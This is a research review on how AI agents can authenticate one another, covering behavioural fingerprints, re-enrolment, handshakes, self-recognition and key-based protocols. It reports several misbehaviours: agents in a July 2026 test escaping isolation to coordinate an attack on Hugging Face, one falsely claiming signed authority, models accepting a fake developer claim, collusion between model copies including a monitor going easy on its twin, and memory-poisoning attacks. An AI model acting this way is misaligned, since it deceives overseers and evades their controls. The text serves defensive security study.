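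Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 32 open-weight models 250 short texts to continue and compared the models' 20 most likely next tokens. The score is the number of tokens on both models' lists divided by the number on either list. A model quantised to 8 bits scored 0.92 against the original, and at 4 bits it scored 0.82 to 0.85. The closest pair of different models, a base model and its chat version, scored 0.81. This is some evidence that the fingerprint can still identify a model after quantisation, though at 4 bits the margin is as small as 0.01.

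Behaviour is much less stable across model generations. Successive generations from one developer scored 0.37 on average, different sizes of the same model scored 0.38, and unrelated models scored 0.22. A threshold loose enough to match B's model after an upgrade would therefore usually accept related models too. Bruckner's one-word answers similarly identified a model's family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

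The same pattern appears in Facchini's results. All 16 runs, on models from five developers, favoured founders from elite universities. The advantage ranged from 0.17 to 0.88, which might help to tell models apart, but it changed from one version to the next. DeepSeek's older model mainly gave these founders more money, while its successor mainly funded them more often.

Fingerprints taken from a model's internal workings can be far more durable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports one that was nearly identical across every fine-tuned version of a Llama model that it tested. This is ideal for tracing a model's origin, but in authentication B would match every other agent built on a version of that Llama model.

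The prompts most sensitive to change, by contrast, are specific to one model. Chauvin and colleagues looked for prompts on which two first tokens are tied as the most likely. Their analysis shows that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change in the weights becomes extremely easy to detect on a tied prompt, and impossible to detect on a prompt with a single most likely token. A prompt tied at one host had 2.4 times the usual odds of being tied at another host of the same model, but only 1.07 times the usual odds of being tied on a different model.

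This tendency has exceptions. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared how often 44 model versions broke rules and found only a moderate resemblance within families, so even shared features may change. A feature can also be both distinctive and durable if someone plants it. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning completely erased the fingerprints planted by Chain & Hash, but that its own fingerprints, planted by teaching the model a body of knowledge instead of set responses, survived much better. A stolen copy of the model would also carry such a fingerprint.

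B's prompt could also supply a distinctive and durable feature. An instruction to round every quote down to a multiple of five would set B apart from most sales agents and survive a change of model, provided the new model followed it. But customers would see the rounding, and a thief could copy the text of the instruction. None of these studies measures how much prompted behaviour survives a change of model.

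### Enrolling again

If B's behaviour has changed too much, its owner can take a new reading and make a new key. This restores the match, but A then receives an unfamiliar public key from something claiming to be B, which is the problem authentication was supposed to solve.

Leshin and colleagues' system adopts the latest reading as its baseline after every change. That suits a monitor, which has to be ready to detect the next change. An authentication system that did the same would accept an impostor as B as soon as it detected the change from the real B.

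B's owner could use the old key to authenticate the new one. Before an update, the owner would run the old and new versions of B side by side. The new version would enrol and produce a new public key, and the old version would recover the old private key and use it to sign the new public key. A could check that signature with the old public key, which it already had.

This works only if the old version is still running. If the host replaces the model without warning, the behaviour needed to recover the old key no longer exists. Facchini found that developers promise between zero and six months' notice of changes, and that in both cases that could be checked, they gave less than promised. B's owner therefore needs another credential for emergencies, such as a private key in secure hardware. Anyone who steals that credential can enrol their own agent as B, so the system is no safer than the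 credential, however distinctive B's behaviour is.

The alternative is to accept a new reading if it is close enough to the last one. Many biometric systems do this with adaptive templates, which are stored profiles that they update as the user changes. An adversary can exploit this by changing the behaviour a little at a time, an attack security researchers call frog-boiling.

Suppose a system re-enrols B whenever its new reading differs from the last in at most 18 answers, and an adversary can influence B's answers by planting material in its memory. Two unrelated 255-bit readings differ in about 127 answers. In the worst case, the adversary could change B's reading to one it has chosen in eight steps, each small enough for the system to accept. On BAAFE's five-day schedule, this would take 40 days. The adversary's own agent could then give the same answers and recover B's key.

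Dibya and colleagues try to prevent this in their typing system with a trust anchor, a fixed reference point that the adapting part mustn't stray far from. While adapting, the system looks for settings that maximise

separation − λ × distance from the anchor

where separation is how much better the user matches the profile than impostors do, and λ sets the strength of the pull back to the anchor. Their error rates come from other people typing the same password, so they don't show how well the anchor resists someone who changes gradually.

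A fuzzy extractor could have an anchor too if B's owner kept the original helper data and required each new reading to open that as well as the latest version. B's accepted readings could then never differ from its first enrolment by more than 18 answers, even if an adversary caused the change. But an honest change of 19 answers would lock B out, and it would need the other credential again. Keeping helper data from several enrolments also increases what a thief can learn about B's readings.

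### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how long A relies on an outdated reading. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose attaching a "Validity Passport" to an agent's behavioural profile. The passport would record the model version, tools, memory policy and sampling settings at the time of measurement, along with the profile's drift status and expiry date. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds a machine-readable list of events that void a profile before it expires, such as a change of model, harness or owner.

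The right lifetime for a profile depends on how often the agent changes. At the 0.86 changes a year that Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025, and assuming that changes come at random, about 7% of profiles would be out of date before a 30-day expiry and 58% before a one-year expiry. At the higher rate in their later study, about 18% would be out of date before a 30-day expiry. These rates cover only changes by the host, and the owner's edits would add to them.

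Facchini recommends a new fairness audit whenever the model changes, rather than at fixed intervals, because the developer decides when the evidence expires. The same reasoning applies to behavioural profiles. A list of events that void a profile covers only the changes that B's owner knows about, so somebody has to detect the others.

### Failure as an alarm

A mismatch in behaviour after an update is useful for detecting change. A change detector doesn't need high min-entropy or secret answers. It should use the questions whose answers are most sensitive to change, whereas a key needs questions whose answers stay stable.

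Such alarms are now cheap. *You've Changed* (2025) compared statistics of a model's writing, which requires text from before and after the change. Chauvin and colleagues' method, which uses the probabilities of a single token, can detect one step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year. If the host doesn't report probabilities, the tied prompts from their later study detect changes nearly as well for about $2.20 a year.

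B's owner could run such a check every hour and suspend B's payments whenever B failed. As in audits for model substitution, the owner would have to vary the test prompts so that the host couldn't recognise them.

The alarm's usefulness also depends on the host. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored one Kimi model on several hosts. The endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, showed no changes, while DeepInfra's set off the alarm at nearly every reading. The next month the system flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. The alarm had detected a real change, but B's owner would have had to ask Parasail to find out that the cause was harmless.

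## How agents recognise one another in practice

Programs recognised one another by their behaviour long before language-model agents existed. Their designers had agreed on that behaviour in advance, and recognising agreed behaviour is much easier than recognising an agent by how it naturally behaves.

### The secret handshake

The economist Arthur Robson described what he called a secret handshake in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), which examines how a population can escape a stable but inefficient way of behaving.

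Suppose animals meet in pairs and each chooses to hunt stag or hare. A hare hunter always gets 1, two stag hunters get 2 each, and an animal that hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hare hunting persists once everyone does it, because an animal that switches to stag alone gets nothing, even though all would do better hunting stag. Robson's solution is a mutant that can give a signal without lowering its payoff. It hunts stag with animals that give the same signal and hare with the rest. The mutant does as well as the others when it meets them and better when it meets its own kind, so the mutants spread.

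Nobody gains by faking the signal in this game, because an animal that signalled and then hunted hare would still get 1. An impostor can gain in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An impostor can therefore give the signal, defect while its partner cooperates, and get 5 points. A fraudster posing as B has the same incentive.

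### The Southampton programs

In 2004 researchers recreated a famous pair of computer tournaments in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma over many rounds. The programs could communicate only through their moves, and the organisers added noise that occasionally turned a move into its opposite. A group from the University of Southampton entered four teams of 28 programs. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains how these programs recognised their teammates.

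Each program opened with a fixed series of moves, whatever its opponent did. With "cooperate" as 1 and "defect" as 0, the series formed a code word. The program compared its opponent's opening with the code words of its own team. Ordinary members cooperated with each other for the rest of the game. When an ordinary member met the team's leader, it cooperated while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round. Ordinary members defected against everyone else. One of the leaders won the tournament, 13% ahead of the runner-up.

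Noise made recognition difficult. If each move goes wrong with probability γ, two programs with openings of L moves both play them correctly with probability

(1 − γ)^(2L)

When noise changes one move in ten, two seven-move openings both get through without an error only 23% of the time. Shorter openings get through more often, but other programs are more likely to play them by accident. The Southampton group solved this with error-correcting codes, as a fuzzy extractor does. In 2004 they used a Hamming code, which turns four bits into seven moves and corrects one error. In 2005 they switched to a BCH code, which turns five bits into 15 moves and corrects up to three errors.

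| Opening | Moves | An unrelated program passes as a teammate | Two teammates recognise each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bits, no correction | 3 | 25% | 53% |
| Hamming code | 7 | 12.5% | 72% |
| BCH code | 15 | 6% | 89% |

These rates are calculated averages over all possible code words. In simulations against 18 other programs, a team of five using the BCH code won 96% of the noisy tournaments. The group also won the real noisy tournament in 2005, by 5%. Many other researchers had entered teams by then, but their teams did much worse with noise than without it.

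### A password that every opponent can read

The code words were short passwords that all the teammates shared. Any program given the right 15 moves could play them, and a Southampton program's moves were visible to every opponent. Someone who had played against the leader would therefore have seen its code word. Anyone else who knew the BCH code had a 1 in 32 chance of guessing it.

To limit this risk, Rogers and colleagues gave the leader a separate code word, because a rival that learned it could make the ordinary members sacrifice themselves. They also had each member check that a supposed teammate kept behaving like one, and start defecting if it didn't. Their main protection was a tournament rule that each pair of programs met only once, so a rival that learned an ordinary member's code word had little chance to learn the leader's. A and B, however, might meet every week, and a fraudster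 can record one conversation and use it in the next.

The code also identified a team rather than an individual, since all the ordinary members used the same word, but that is enough for collusion. The Southampton programs took points from every outsider they met and gave points to their leader, which lowered their own scores. Sales agents from rival companies could collude in a similar way by opening a negotiation with an odd series of offers and refusing to undercut any agent that answered with the right series. A fixed series would at least leave a pattern in the logs that a regulator could look for.

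### Whether models recognise their own writing

Copies of one language model might not need a handshake if they could recognise each other's writing. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, tested this with a version of banks' security questions. They asked ten models to write questions whose answers would help each model recognise itself. All ten then answered a sample of the questions without being told their purpose. After the researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer, each model had to pick out its own answer from a set that included one, two or four others.

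No model recognised itself consistently, although on a few questions a particular model found its own answer more than 90% of the time, often because the answer had a characteristic opening, was a refusal, or used unusual formatting. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time. Both models apparently picked the better answer, regardless of which model wrote it. The pattern was much the same when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred, without mentioning authorship.

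Other early studies had more positive results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Panickssery and colleagues found some self-recognition in 2024 and greatly strengthened it with further training, while Laine and colleagues found it in some models but not others.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to say whether it had written a given text. Only one text in ten was its own, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500. When they had to name the author from a list of all ten, they were right about 10% of the time, no better than chance. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although such models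 had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning suggests that they associated good writing with those two families.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement to differences in method. The 21 models they tested recognised their own text better when choosing between two texts than when judging one alone. Results also depended on the text's subject and on whether the text appeared in the conversation as the user's words or as the model's own earlier reply.

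Quality again explained much of the result. The models were nearly always right when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. To allow for this, St. Amand and colleagues estimated how each model would do against an equally strong rival. In the easiest format, 21 of 23 model configurations came out above 50%, and for 17 of them the result was unlikely to be due to chance. So some current models probably recognise their own writing to some extent. Further training on a small set of examples improved the skill in three smaller models. The improvement carried over to formats not used in the training, and it also made the models prefer their own text when judging quality.

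A model may also react to its own writing without being able to report that it does. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models answer the same questions and then read all five sets of answers. They used Shannon entropy to measure how uncertain each model was about the next word. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own text than when reading any other model's. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion weights and clear in models with about 70 billion.

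One experiment comes closer to distinguishing configured agents than most research on fingerprints does. A single Llama model wrote texts under eight different personas, then read the results under each one. Its uncertainty was lowest when it read a text under the same persona it had used to write it. A copy of B might therefore react differently to B's messages than to those of another agent on the same model. But the personas included a pirate and a scientist, which are much easier to tell apart than two sales agents. To use the effect, A would also need a copy of B with its prompt, which would let A impersonate B.

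A's ability to recognise its own writing would do little to help it authenticate B, however accurate that ability became. If they run on different models, A can tell only that it didn't write B's messages. If they run on the same model, A would find B's messages familiar, but also those of any fraudster using that model. An outside classifier can at least learn to recognise the style of B's model.

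The more likely use for self-recognition is collusion. Davidson and colleagues imagine two copies of one AI lawyer working for opposite sides in a dispute. If one copy recognised the other, it could simulate the other's next move, or favour the other without telling its own client. St. Amand and colleagues worry that a model assigned to monitor another copy of itself might let that copy's errors pass.

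### Models that invent their own identity tests

An agent that can't recognise its counterpart might ask it questions. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) examined what happens when a model writes the questions itself. Abbas and Xu falsely claimed to have helped develop five models, and none of the models accepted the claim. They then asked each model to write questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user.

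Claude refused because it could not check the answers. ChatGPT asked some questions but said that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote tests, marked the answers and accepted the researchers' false claim to be developers, and Qwen welcomed them back to the team. The researchers drew their answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge. Mistral had asked about an undisclosed dataset and private evaluation results, although it had no record to compare the answers with.

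The study covers five models and one scenario, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. But the reason for the failure is general. A bank can use a security question because the customer gave it the answer when opening the account. A model that invents a question has no such answer on file. It can judge only whether the reply sounds right, and a fraudster with a language model can easily produce one that does. If A did keep B's enrolled answers on file, the test would still be open to replay and copying.

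Responses from Qwen and Mistral stated that accepting the claim gave the supposed developer no new privileges. Abbas and Xu take this as evidence that a mistake about identity need not lead to a mistake about access. That would do little to protect A's owner, because A already has permission to pay suppliers, and a fraudster whom A mistakes for B could exploit that permission without any extra privileges.

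### Agents that began signing their messages

In July 2026 a large group of agents had to deal with impersonation without instructions. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository and used it to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

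Most of the attackers ran on the same unreleased model. They chose their own names, and nothing prevented an agent from posting under another agent's name. Some names were easy to confuse, such as 23619B, 23619E and 23619F. At about seven in the morning on 13 July, one agent announced that it had mixed up names and accidentally impersonated another agent and set off an action. A different agent suspected that someone might be impersonating others on purpose.

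An agent then posted a public key under its name and began signing its messages. Several others checked the signatures, and one of them posted that it had verified an instruction before following it. Another agent created its own key pair and decided to sign only important messages. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published a key, and together they had signed 429 messages.

That is under 1% of the 63,363 messages with meaningful content that the investigators counted. The percentage understates how widely the agents adopted the practice on 13 July, because the total includes several days before signing began. Wijk and colleagues didn't find the transcript of the agent that started signing, so nobody knows how that agent arrived at the idea.

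The scheme relied on trust on first use, which means accepting the first key that appears under a name and checking later messages against it. System administrators often do the same when they connect to a new server. This method exposes an impostor who arrives later, but an impostor who posts the first key keeps the name. The agents had no earlier trusted record linking names to keys. The method may still have been enough for them, since they mainly needed to know whether two messages came from the same agent, whereas A needs to know whether B works for the supplier.

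A signature also protects only those who check it. One agent considered verifying a signed message, apparently decided not to, and ran the script anyway. It then reported that it had acted on signed authority.

The agents may have chosen keys over behaviour simply because signing is the textbook solution and their training had presumably included many examples of it. Behaviour would still have been a poor alternative here, because most of the agents shared a model and had similar tasks, and they wrote many of their messages as short directory names, which leave little room for a personal style.

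### What current protocols establish

Commercial systems for agents also rely mainly on keys and tokens. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, connects agents to tools such as calendars and databases. MCP supports OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The program receives a token and sends it with each request. The token shows what its holder may do, but not necessarily which agent holds it. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) states that MCP's core specification doesn't define an identity for agents or a way for two agents to authenticate each other.

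The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released, is closer to what A and B need. Each agent publishes an Agent Card that describes its skills and how to reach it. A signature on the card can show that nobody has altered it, but A2A uses web encryption and OAuth for login. The encryption relies on certificates that link a public key to a web domain, so A could check that it had reached the supplier's domain, but not who built the agent there or what code it runs. A signed card may also contain false claims. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Trustwave in which a malicious agent used its card to attract tasks that should have gone to others.

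Inside companies, the most mature option is SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs. A local authority checks properties of a program as it runs and gives it a certificate that soon expires. This avoids long-lived passwords in configuration files and can distinguish thousands of copies of one agent. Ramil and colleagues point out that it identifies the container, not the model weights inside it. For A to accept such a certificate from B, A's company would also have to trust the authority that the supplier uses.

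Decentralised identifiers don't need a single authority. B's owner creates a pair of keys and publishes an identifier, often on a blockchain, with a document that lists the public key. Anyone can create an identifier under any name, so an identifier by itself does no more than the keys in the July incident. A verifiable credential adds a statement signed by someone A already trusts. For example, the supplier could state that the identifier belongs to its sales agent. Xu and colleagues tested such a system on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, where the operations took seconds and cost less than a dollar.

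Some designs also attest to the software an agent is running. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, argue that a key proves only that whoever uses it has it, so they use the agent's program as its identity. The agent produces a zero-knowledge proof that the code it is running matches the code its owner registered, and the verifier can check the proof in milliseconds without seeing the code. If the agent rents its model from another company, the proof would presumably cover the code around the model but not the model itself.

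### One exchange, step by step

In *AgentDID*, the agent that wants proof sends a fresh random number, and the other agent signs it together with its own credential. A and B can each check the other this way. Suppose the supply contract lists B's identifier, so A knows which identifier to expect.

1. A sends B its identifier and a new random number.
2. B chooses a random number of its own. It signs both numbers, both identifiers and the details of the connection, then sends A its number, the signature and its credential from the supplier.
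3. A looks up B's public key and checks the signature. It also checks that the supplier signed the credential and that the credential hasn't expired or lost its validity.
4. A signs the same items with its own private key and sends B the signature and a credential from A's company.
5. B checks them in the same way.

The fresh numbers rule out replay, and the signed identifiers and connection details rule out a relay. B also checks A, because B may be about to reveal a confidential discount. The harness can do all the calculations without the language models, so an agent's mood, memory or latest update doesn't affect the result.

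The message with the new bank details must then travel over the same protected connection or carry its own signature. Otherwise a fraudster could wait for the two agents to authenticate each other and then send a forged message separately.

### When the credentials leak

The exchange is only as secure as B's private key, and many organisations don't give each agent its own key. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities.

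Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, accepted whoever sent a valid access token as the agent it belonged to. In early 2026, the security company Wiz found that a misconfigured database had exposed about 1.5 million of these tokens. A thief could have used them to post as any of the affected agents without imitating its style.

Ordinary cryptography could have prevented the worst of this. If the agents had signed challenges with private keys, Moltbook could have stored only their public keys, and a thief would have learned nothing useful by reading them. The database would still have needed protection from changes. Wiz found that outsiders could also write to it, so an attacker could have replaced an agent's public key with their own.

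Storing readings of agents' behaviour instead of tokens wouldn't have been safer for Moltbook, since those readings could have leaked in the same way. Moltbook could replace leaked tokens in moments, but if the readings had leaked, owners would have had to change how their agents behaved.

### Watching behaviour after login

None of the protocols above uses behaviour to identify an agent, though some newer proposals use it to check whether an agent that has already logged in is acting as it should.

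This addresses a problem that keys can't. If a malicious document causes B to send out false bank details, B still has its private key and its signatures are still valid, but its behaviour has changed. The Southampton programs similarly kept monitoring an opponent after it had given the right code word. Ramil and colleagues' check for swapped models also runs alongside a conventional key. Xu and colleagues' system requires evidence about an agent's current state, such as its workload and context, because an agent with a valid identity may misrepresent what it can do.

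Alarms from such a monitor need a cautious response. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 sessions involve a hijacked agent, and the monitor catches nine of them but wrongly flags 2% of the honest sessions. It will raise about 200 false alarms and nine real ones. A company that blocked every flagged agent would mostly block honest ones, so it would do better to delay the payment and have a person call the supplier.

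Zou and colleagues object to letting such monitoring determine what an agent may do, because a faulty policy or a compromised monitor could widen an agent's powers without anyone noticing. They would write the limits into the agent's signed credential, so that no later decision can extend them. The supplier could, for instance, authorise B to quote prices and accept orders but not to change bank details. A would then refuse the new bank details even if the message really came from B.
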